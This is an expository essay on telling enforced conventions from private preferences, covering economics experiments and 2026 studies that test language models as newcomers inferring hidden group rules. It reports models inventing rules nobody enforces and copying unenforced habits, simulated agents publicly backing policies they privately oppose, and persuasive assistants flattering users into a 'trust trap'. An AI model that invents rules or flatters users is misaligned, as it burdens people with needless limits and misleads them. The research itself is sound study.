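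Suppose a player counts each dollar as 1. In the standard version, splitting equally instead of keeping everything costs her $5 and improves the rating by 1.67, so she splits if γ is above 2.99. In the bully version, the rating improves by 1.83, so she splits if γ is above 2.73. A player with a γ of 2.85 would therefore keep all the money in the standard version and split it equally in the bully version. Someone who saw her play only once could easily conclude that she was selfish, or that she loved equality, depending on the version. Krupka and Weber estimate that people would give up about $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately, and their estimate was fairly stable across several experiments.

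The method assumes that people match their answers by thinking of a norm rather than something else that stands out, such as the first option on the list. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found encouraging evidence for this. They got much the same ratings from people who divided the money, people who received it and people with no stake in it. The ratings also depend on whose answers people are trying to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, used this to study norms of tipping and punctuality, which vary between countries. They had participants match answers with either someone from the same university or someone selected by birthplace.

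Krupka and Weber's method measures the wrong thing for conventions, because it asks what people ought to do and explicitly sets aside what they merely tend to do. Nearly all Bostonians would presumably rate both driving on the left and driving drunk as very inappropriate, so the ratings would not show that only the rule about which side to drive on is arbitrary. A researcher could get closer by asking for ratings of a Boston in which everyone else drove on the left. Driving on the left would then become appropriate, but driving drunk would not. However, this requires people to imagine a different society, which Burge's isolated speakers, who believe no other language is possible, could not do.

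The ratings also do not measure what people privately want. If everyone wrongly thinks others approve of a practice, they will earn the bonus by reporting approval.

### Measuring tastes before people see what others do

In *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) measured tastes and social influence separately in the same people. They point out that ordinary observation mixes the two, especially because people tend to choose friends with similar tastes. Someone with unusual tastes may look like a rebel even if she pays no attention to others.

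Their experiment dealt with these problems in several steps:

1. Each of 174 students made 50 choices between pairs of paintings and 50 choices between possible answers to quiz questions, without seeing anyone else's choices. After each choice, they indicated how strong their preference was.
2. The researchers used these answers to predict choices the student had not yet made. If she preferred C to A and B to C, for example, she should prefer B to A.
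3. The student then made ten new choices of each kind after seeing what five other people had chosen. Those five had chosen without seeing anyone else's choices.

Predicting the preference mattered because a student who had already chosen B over A might have stuck to B just to be consistent. The method assumes preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers B to C and C to A also prefers B to A.

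Taste and social influence both affected the choices, and a model with both predicted behavior better than a model with only one. How much each mattered depended on the task. Suppose someone moderately prefers B (0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1) and believes that 80 percent of others would choose A. Under the experiment's average estimates, she would choose B about 59 percent of the time if B were a painting, but only about 8 percent if it were a quiz answer. This difference makes sense because other people's answers are evidence about the right answer to a question, but not about which painting she will enjoy.

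Conformity also depended on whether students could be rewarded or penalized. In some sessions, an outsider looked at the choices and picked one person to receive an extra 10 euros, while in others the outsider picked someone to lose 10 euros. With paintings, the chance of a reward made students conform less, and the risk of a penalty made them conform more. Neither had a clear effect on the quiz. A learner that estimated b from someone's behavior when she feared punishment would therefore overestimate how much she would conform elsewhere.

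Dvorak and Fischbacher remark that it is virtually impossible to work out how people respond to others from their average behavior alone. Unlike a passive observer, they knew what each student preferred before she saw the others' choices and decided which choices she saw, and their results depended on both.

They also suggest that social norms are not arbitrary, because in simulations based on their estimates, the option that most people ended up choosing usually matched the group's average taste. This is a reasonable conclusion about paintings, where people have tastes to begin with and can express them before they see what is popular. It is much weaker for which side of the road to drive on, since most people never had a taste for one side that could have influenced the outcome. Drivers in Boston learned to drive among people who already kept right, so they never made the uninfluenced choice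 that the experiment was designed to measure. The simulations also assume that tastes stay fixed as people interact.

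## Whether current AI systems can tell an enforced rule from a habit

Two studies from late 2026 test language models for normative competence, the ability to work out from sanctions what a group forbids. Each puts a newcomer into a group that enforces an arbitrary rule. The rule is invented, so a model that follows it has probably learned it from the group rather than in training. Each study also includes a test in which the group has habits that nobody enforces.

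### A debate group with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn and colleagues have a newcomer join a group that debates difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer is a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the two established members run on GPT-5 Nano. Over three rounds, the members read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The newcomer answers more accurately when it can read what the others wrote, so it has something to gain by fitting in.

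The established members follow one of 48 invented rules. A rule might require a symbol such as a check mark, a message of fewer than 30 words, using the word "true" exactly twice, or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's last message broke the rule, the others answer only "No response" and never explain what was wrong. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the group works through 50 questions.

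Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer nothing but a memory of the last ten debates. It rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. A version that ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also largely failed to follow the rule. They then added a "normative module", in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

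- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the group's earlier conversations.
- Infer + Edit writes down what the rule seems to be, then edits the message to fit.
- The Contrastive module compares the established members' messages with those that got the newcomer shut out.
- The Theory of Mind module estimates what each member believes the rule to be before it settles on a guess.

The modules helped a lot, but how much depended on the model and the rule. On average, the newcomer followed the rule 68.5 percent of the time when the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, and about 35 percent of the time when it ran on Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. It did best on rules that required inserting something, such as a symbol, which it followed 61 percent of the time. It followed rules that required an exact count only 17 percent of the time. Some differences had nothing to do with the logic of the rule. With Direct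 Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but the same rule with "zorbax" only 1.6 percent of the time. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the newcomer missed the rule, since it may have inferred that "true" had to appear exactly twice and then miscounted.

Some of the improvement from the modules may come from hints in their instructions rather than from their design. The instructions for three of them mention a hidden norm or criterion to find, and those for Direct Edit ask it to match the group's way of communicating. The newcomer with only a memory got no such hint and was told to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage.

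### Copying what nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members quirks that had no effect on whether anyone answered. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The module wrote that every message must contain all four. In another run, the rule was to include a star, but the module wrote that the requirement was "velmish".

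This is over-imitation, or copying actions that neither the task nor any enforced rule requires. The newcomers that followed the rule best also copied quirks the most, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which focus most on sanctions, reduced this copying somewhat but did not eliminate it.

These results probably make the newcomers look more confused than they were. The measure counts an interaction as over-imitation if the newcomer copied any of the quirks. A newcomer that copied each of three quirks half the time, independently, would score 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single rule that it followed just as often. Copying also carried no penalty, while wrongly leaving out a required star would lose the newcomer access to the discussion. A newcomer that was unsure whether the group required a star therefore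 had reason to add one, just as guests at a formal dinner have reason to copy their neighbors.

In a more revealing test, Wynn and colleagues gave the other members quirks that used up space, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, so copying the quirks would leave less room for its answer, and told both the newcomer and the modules about the limit. A newcomer that could tell the rule from the quirks would have left the quirks out. But accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module. With Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model, both fell by more than half.

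The drop was especially large for the combinations that had copied most before, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that the newcomers kept copying. They are probably right, but the experiment changed both the quirks and the disadvantage of copying them. A lightning bolt may be harder to notice in a transcript full of sonnets. Testing the same long quirks with and without the word limit would show how much of the drop came from the disadvantage.

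### Selective copying in children

Wynn and colleagues contrast their newcomers with children, who also over-imitate but can be selective. They cite a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant giving up something valuable.

Psychologists first noticed over-imitation, the copying of unnecessary steps, with a puzzle box. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes how chimpanzees that could see how the box worked skipped the unnecessary steps in a demonstration, while three- and four-year-old children copied them. One explanation is that children assume a pointless action is how things are done. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, children copy differently depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a convention. This makes sense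 because someone can usually skip unnecessary steps and still open a box, but usually can't leave out part of a bow and still do it correctly.

Other research suggests that people copy less selectively. *Social Learning in the Real-World* studied children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, and found so much copying that it looked indiscriminate. It discusses a theory that people copy everything first and remove the useless parts later. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children preferred to copy kind demonstrators over unkind ones only once they knew of more than one way to do the task.

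The difference between children and models is therefore less sharp than Wynn and colleagues suggest. People copy a great deal but become selective when they have a reason to, such as a drawback to copying or a known alternative. The newcomers had such a reason in the word-limit test and apparently did not respond to it. But no person took that test. Most adults would surely drop the sonnet, but it is less clear that they would work out which of several small symbols mattered.

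### Unwritten rules in a café

*NormGym*, by Binze Li and colleagues, uses movement instead of conversation. Two of the researchers also worked on *Reading the Room*, so the studies are not fully independent. A newcomer enters a simulated café, a grid of squares shared with several other agents, to run an errand such as taking a seat and then leaving by a certain door. One of 50 hidden rules applies to everyone. A rule might ban the left door, forbid moving on two turns in a row, make the line for the counter zigzag, or assign seats by shirt color.

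Agents can break the rule, but a red X immediately marks the offender for all to see. The offender loses 20 points, twice what it earns for completing either part of its errand. The test goes as follows:

1. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses an action and updates a written guess about the rule.
2. At least one other agent doesn't know the rule, which gives the newcomer some punishments to observe.
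3. The newcomer's last guess is then fixed, and it runs new errands in the café and in an unfamiliar building, such as a bank or library.
4. In each of these errands, an agent that ignored the rule and took the shortest route would break it.

Joint success means finishing the whole errand without breaking the rule. This table gives the percentages for errands in the café.

| | Where to go | When and how to move | Lining up | Sharing seats, doors and space | All rules |
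|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rule stated | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human performances | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers stated the rule, so its main difficulty was learning the rule rather than obeying it. What the models learned mostly carried over to new places, and Opus 5 still scored 51.3 percent in unfamiliar buildings. Four smaller open models scored 3.3 percent or less in the café. Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners from scratch, with a million steps of practice on each rule. They learned mainly to avoid punishment by standing still, waiting on about 55 percent of their turns.

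The human figure in the table uses the best performance on each rule, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so about four people attempted each one. If each person had an even chance of mastering a rule, at least one of the four would master it 94 percent of the time. The figure shows that people could solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

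### Ignoring 173 counterexamples

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking rules and getting punished. They learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from permitted behavior.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none were punished. The model kept its guess until step 96, when it received a penalty for a move of its own.

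The evidence was strongly against the guess. Even if the group had punished only one violation in 20, the chance that 173 in a row would go unpunished is about one in 7,000. The model's short memory only partly explains the error, because its record of the last ten steps would have covered about 30 of these moves on average. But the record may have led the model to focus on itself, since *NormGym* mentions that it marked the newcomer's own punishments but doesn't mention other agents'. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

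This weakness is particularly serious for telling rules from habits, because the best sign that a practice is only a habit is that people who depart from it go unpunished. A model that ignores unpunished behavior will miss that sign.

Li and colleagues tried to correct the weakness by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 33 of the rules and testing it on the other 17. In the most successful training, the model learned both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the rule. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4 to 83.6 percent, but its joint success rose only from zero to 13.7 percent, or 7 of 51 test errands. Its guesses still hardly changed after it watched other agents, and it became little better at discovering a rule over a long visit. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

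### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely imitating the group. For eight rules on which the model had a perfect score, they gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The others all left by the same door when the rule was about how to move, and paused after every step when it was about places or sharing. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never named the habit as the rule. This seems to contradict the indiscriminate copying in the debate group, but the tests differ in several ways.

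| | Debate group | Café with an added habit |
|---|---|---|
| Models that inferred the rule | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sanction | no useful reply to a whole message | a red X for a particular move |
| Whose punishments the newcomer sees | its own | its own and other agents' |
| Who has the habit | individual members | all the other agents |
| What counts as failure | copying the habit | breaking the rule or not finishing |

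GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the debate study, which may explain much of the difference. But greater skill did not prevent copying in the debate group, where the newcomers that followed the rule best copied the most. The sanctions were also easier to interpret in the café, because a red X points to one move, while a refusal to answer could be a response to anything in a message. On the other hand, a habit that everyone shares should be harder to tell from a rule than one member's quirk, so in that respect GPT-5.6 Sol had the harder task.

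The studies also define failure differently. An agent could copy the others' pauses, finish its errand late, and still get a perfect score as long as it didn't break the rule. When the habit was to leave by a particular door, the newcomer's errand specified which door to use, so the newcomer had a strong reason not to copy the others. The perfect scores therefore show that the habits did little harm, but not that the model recognized them as habits.

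The model's written guesses are better evidence, and they show some influence from the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol missed a ban on the bottom door, one of the two rules on which its performance fell. It inferred nonexistent rules about lining up and giving way from the other agents' pauses, though it did not guess that pausing itself was the rule. Li and colleagues chose rules that the model had already mastered, so they do not know how much a habit would interfere with rules it found difficult.

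The models invented rules even when no habit had been added. Of the rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43 percent had no basis in the real rule and another 29 percent only repeated its instructions. In one run it correctly described a line that bent to the left, then added a compulsory route to the exit and areas where nobody should walk. Such inventions don't reduce joint success if the newcomer can obey them and still finish. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner had the same problem in the orchard.

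The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to. Capable models often find the enforced rule, but they add others that nobody enforces. Researchers could test whether GPT-5.6 Sol really copies less by putting it in the debate group or counting how often it pauses in the café. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but there seem to be no public results for them on either test.

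### Whether models mistake rules for tastes

Both studies test whether a model can learn a rule, but not whether it infers that people like what the rule requires. A newcomer that adds a lightning bolt to its messages would get the same score whether it had inferred that the group demands lightning bolts or that its members love them and ignore anyone who doesn't share their taste. In the café, simple planning programs control the other agents, so there are no such tastes for a model to infer.

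There seems to be no published test in which a model observes people following a convention and then reports what they want. The nearest evidence is *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), which compared five models with two groups of people. Both the models and the people judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. In the main comparison, people rated the doctor's sense of duty 2.55 points higher on a six-point scale when the doctor reported the fraud, but rated the doctor's wish to help others no higher. All five models rated the wish to help higher as well, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

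People apparently thought that duty was enough to explain why someone reported fraud, while the models also inferred a desire to report it. A model that treated conventions the same way would infer from a guest's thank-you note both that custom required it and that she enjoyed writing it. But reporting fraud is a moral choice that often hurts the person who makes it, so it is a poor stand-in for following a convention. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind current ones.

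Other tests cover parts of the problem. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) examines whether models consider which restaurants are open when they infer what food someone likes. This requires them to consider the person's circumstances, but not what other people expect of that person. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has models explain a controversial action by either the person's character or the situation, and compares their answers as the person acting and as an observer. The situation could include a convention, but the test does not examine conventions separately. *ZenGen* (2026), a scheme for evaluating models' social abilities, includes the distinction between moral, conventional and personal matters.

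In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea describe situations in which a custom and a preference conflict, such as a guest in Japan who would rather keep her shoes on. The description states both, so the model has to choose which to follow but doesn't have to work out which is which. The researchers' survey of people comes closer to testing that distinction, because it asks participants separately what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

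Material for a direct test may already exist. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated group discussions among 20 agents, 16 of whom were instructed to oppose a policy privately. Depending on the model, between 64 and 94 percent of these opponents made neutral or supportive public statements. Researchers could show the discussions to another model and ask what the agents privately want. They would know the right answer because the experimenter assigned it, whereas the private views of most human groups are not known this way. A model that reported broad support would be mistaking conformity for approval.

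## When an AI system needs to know the difference

The harm from confusing a convention with a preference depends on the system's task and on which one it mistakes for the other. A model that mistakes conformity for approval may do no harm if it only has to behave acceptably, but the same mistake could be serious in a system that advises a government.

### What each error costs

A system that mistakes a convention for a preference may defend an arrangement nobody likes, or treat people's conformity as consent. It may also apply the convention to people who follow a different one. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a hypothetical receptionist robot in western Europe that asks visitors to uncover their faces because most people there leave theirs uncovered at work. Some Muslim women would have good reason to object.

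A system that makes the opposite error may disregard something people care about. If it classed those women's clothing as a local dress code, it might advise one of them to dress differently when she moved to a city where few people dressed that way. If she dresses that way out of faith, she would want to continue wherever she lived.

In the driving example, suppose an adviser has to decide whether a town that keeps right should switch to the left, and can't tell from the traffic whether its drivers are reluctant or enthusiasts. With the values used earlier, each reluctant driver would gain about 2 from a switch, and each enthusiast would lose about 3.9. If these are the only possibilities, and a unit of value counts the same in both, the adviser should recommend the switch only if it is more than 66 percent sure that the drivers are reluctant. This calculation leaves out the expense of switching.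 A private survey might help the adviser decide.

### Fitting in

Shah's claim that following norms may be enough to avoid catastrophe is most plausible for systems with limited jobs, such as a self-driving car that only has to keep to the side of the road that local drivers use.

Even a system that only tries to fit in can affect a practice that people privately dislike. *The seven troubles* argues that a robot following such a norm becomes false evidence that the norm is popular. Dissenters may then feel more alone and keep quiet for longer. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the effect seems more worrying when millions of assistants recommend the same custom than when one robot follows it in a lobby.

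Fitting in is also harder while a practice is changing. When COVID-19 arrived, many Europeans stopped shaking hands within a few weeks. A robot that treated the first refusals as rudeness would have kept offering its hand. But if it had dropped a rule whenever it saw someone break it, it would have lost rules that people still wanted. A robot that understood a handshake as one way to show friendliness could more easily have accepted a wave instead.

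### Advising on reform

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives take a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 across the country. Only 4 percent had a wife who worked outside the home, but 82 percent agreed that women should be allowed to. An AI system that inferred these men's opinions from whether their wives worked would have been wrong about most of them.

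Although the men had a financial incentive to guess accurately, 92 percent underestimated how many others supported women's right to work outside the home. To check whether men were just giving a respectable answer about their own views, Bursztyn and colleagues showed half the sample a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported. Only some lists included women's right to work outside the home. The difference between the average counts implied 80 percent support, almost the same as when men were asked directly.

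An earlier experiment in Riyadh tested whether correcting these beliefs would change behavior. It involved 500 married men, in sessions of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others. The sessions went as follows:

1. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87 percent agreed.
2. They guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.
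3. Half of the men, selected at random, saw the true figure.
4. Each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs.

Of the men not given the information, 23 percent chose the service, and the information raised this share by 9 percentage points. The whole effect came from men who had guessed too low, whose rate rose from 21 percent to about 33 percent. When Bursztyn and colleagues telephoned the men again three to five months later, 16 percent of those who had seen the true figure reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. The study was too small to show whether more wives were working.

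An AI adviser that learned from behavior would have confirmed each man's mistaken belief. But misperception explains only part of the behavior. About two-thirds of the men who had guessed too low still took the gift card after they saw the true figure. A man can also agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to do so.

The men's answers don't show what women wanted, either. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Only 18 percent chose the malls, but the share was 15 points higher among women who first heard about the 82 percent figure. Some women's apparent preference for working at home therefore depended on what they thought men believed. But most of the informed women still chose to work at home, and a reformer who assumed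 that they too were only conforming might ignore a real preference.

People misjudge one another's opinions elsewhere too. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) reports that people in all 11 countries it studied underestimated how many others were concerned about the climate. However, a study of farmers in southern China shows that correcting people's beliefs about one another does not always change an unpopular norm.

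### Keeping a rule for the sake of tradition

The Derung people of one village in Yunnan often farm together and usually divide the harvest equally between households, even if one household supplied twice as many workers. In *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) had villagers play an ultimatum game with 25 kilograms of rice. The household that proposed the division had supplied two workers, and the one that could refuse it had supplied one.

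Of 72 villagers surveyed after the game, 52 thought it best to divide the rice by labor, and 51 correctly guessed that most others would agree. Yet 57 percent of proposers offered half. They had little to fear from offering less, since 19 of the 20 responders would have accepted a division by labor. In real life too, villagers rarely expected anyone to disapprove of a different division.

Eight proposers preferred to divide by labor and expected others to prefer it too, but they offered half anyway. All eight said they were following tradition, and one explained that "what people think is just what people think."

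Most villagers thought another rule was better, but many of them still wanted to do what they had always done. A reformer could easily miss this by reading the equal divisions as approval or the survey as a demand for change. Yan and colleagues interviewed only a small number of people in one village, and other norms surely do depend on sanctions. Still, these villagers care about their custom, even if it could easily have been different.

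### When everyone knows that a norm is out of date

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people's preferences, so they know exactly when a norm has outlasted people's preference for it. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) did this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the members paired off at random and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Anyone whose partner chose the other color paid a penalty, which was larger if their own color was rare.

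Over the following rounds, members began one by one to earn more from green, until all of them did. Everyone knew in advance how the payoffs would change, so ignorance of others' preferences, which Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy had examined in earlier work on bad norms, could not explain why a group stayed with blue.

The driving model describes the choice well. Let t be the extra reward for green, b the largest penalty for a mismatch, and p the share of the group choosing green. If people make no mistakes, green becomes the better choice when b(2p − 1) + t is above zero, which happens once p passes

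0.5 − t/(2b).

This is the tipping threshold. If t is 14 percent of b, 43 percent of the group must choose green before the rest gain by following. If t is 40 percent of b, the threshold is 30 percent. Some people will switch earlier, hoping to speed up the change, so Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would switch if the threshold was below about 35 percent.

| What differed | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
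|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| News of preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Bonus for leading the way | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

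The prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. In the baseline groups, an observer would have seen people choose blue to the end, although by then all of them would have been better off with green.

In the groups that set their own penalties, members raised the penalty over time, especially after losing money in a mismatch themselves. An AI system that took harsher penalties as a sign of stronger support would have concluded that blue was becoming more popular, even though members' preferences were moving to green.

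The results also matter for an assistant that advises one person. Most people who led the way would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in groups that switched. Telling someone to be the first to choose green would therefore usually have been bad advice for that person, even though switching was good for the group. A poll worked much better than faster news of others' choices, which mostly showed would-be leaders that nobody was following. However, the participants were students choosing colors for money, and a real reformer would not know b and t.

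### Choosing a standard

Suppose two offices merge, and an AI system has to recommend a single way of writing dates. One office puts the day first and the other the month. If the employees only want to match their colleagues, the system can choose whichever format is easier to introduce. But someone may put the year first because it keeps her files in order, and a system that only counted formats would treat her as an exception. The system should ask what people use the dates for as well as which format they use.

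A standard also affects people who join later. If the system chose the larger office's format because it was "preferred", and then recommended it to other companies for that reason, it could turn one office's head count into a general claim about what people like.

### Acting where no rule exists

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system facing a situation no rule or local custom covers should ask what the people affected would agree to. Contractualism is the view that fair agreement of this kind determines how people should treat one another. Working out the ideal agreement usually takes too much time and effort, so people store the results of past bargains as rules. "Resource-rational" means using such shortcuts when the effort they save outweighs the accuracy they lose.

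On this view, a rule serves a purpose but only approximates it. A sign may say "emergency vehicles only", but a doctor in an ordinary car may have good reason to enter, while an ambulance driver visiting a friend does not. A town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but it has little reason to enforce the ban against a New Year's Eve party if all the neighbors have agreed to it.

Levine and colleagues express the idea mathematically. Let Δuᵢ be what person i gains from an arrangement, compared with no cooperation, and let C be the cost of finding the arrangement. The system chooses the method of reasoning that maximizes the expected value of

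Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C.

Multiplying the gains favors arrangements that benefit everyone. If two neighbors each gain 3, the product is 9, but if one gains 6 and the other gains nothing, the product is 0. Following a rule takes little effort, simulating a negotiation takes more, and consulting the people themselves may take the most. The system should use a more demanding method only if it expects the improvement in the result to outweigh the extra effort.

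They tested this on four language models with 240 cases an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half of the cases, everyone would benefit from breaking the usual rule. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first decided which method to use fell between the two in accuracy and length.

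The experiment shows that models can apply the theory when asked to. It doesn't show that the theory is correct, because the researchers used the theory to decide which answers were right. More importantly for conventions, the cases described the possible benefits and harms and who would receive them, all of which a system that watches people has to infer.

That is the most serious objection to the proposal. To find a rule's purpose, the system needs to know Δuᵢ, which depends on what people want. It can't learn from traffic in one town whether drivers would gain or lose by switching sides of the road, so calling the rule a stored agreement doesn't help. The system may also infer an agreement that never existed. If it assumed that Saudi households reflected a bargain acceptable to all, it would attribute to most young married men a view they rejected, and it would have no evidence that women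 had accepted anything.

Levine and colleagues have a partial answer. Their formula allows for uncertainty about what people want, and a system can use it to decide when asking is worthwhile. This is an advantage over a learner that treats every rule as final. But the answers depend on how the system asks. A public meeting in Riyadh might have produced the opposite result from an anonymous survey. Among the Derung, a simulated negotiation would probably lead the system to recommend dividing the harvest by labor, unless it also had information about how much people valued doing what they had always done.

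### Keeping up with changing norms

Even a system that correctly learns what people want may later hold them back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way toward her current values. Because the assistant influences her, her values also move a fraction α of the way toward its estimate. They move a further fraction w of the way toward the values that would suit current conditions.

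In the simplest case, with one user and conditions that change at a steady speed v, her values lag behind by

v(α + λ)/(λw).

With the paper's usual settings (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. If α rises to 0.5, the lag triples to 0.24. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant learns five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048. An assistant with an outdated model of its user therefore does the most harm when it is also persuasive.

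The user may not notice when the assistant is out of date, because she judges it by how well it matches her own values, which may be out of date too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it harder to escape. They also describe a "double stagnation", in which institutions follow public opinion and so slow down too. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn from conditions, conditions change at a third of the speed they otherwise would with the usual settings. The fraction would be half if assistants had no influence.

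As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant reduce its influence and learn faster when its user's values no longer suit the conditions around her. This works well in the simulations, but the assistant has to know which values would suit those conditions. A real assistant would have to infer this, perhaps from the behavior of people who are conforming to an old norm. In the model, adapting is also beneficial by definition, although the researchers acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty.

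The model treats everything a person holds as a value, so it doesn't represent conventions separately. An assistant that did could often adapt with less guesswork. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, such an assistant would have needed to update only its record of where other people drove. An assistant that had recorded driving on the left as one of its user's values would have kept encouraging her to do it, into oncoming traffic, until it revised its estimate of what she valued.
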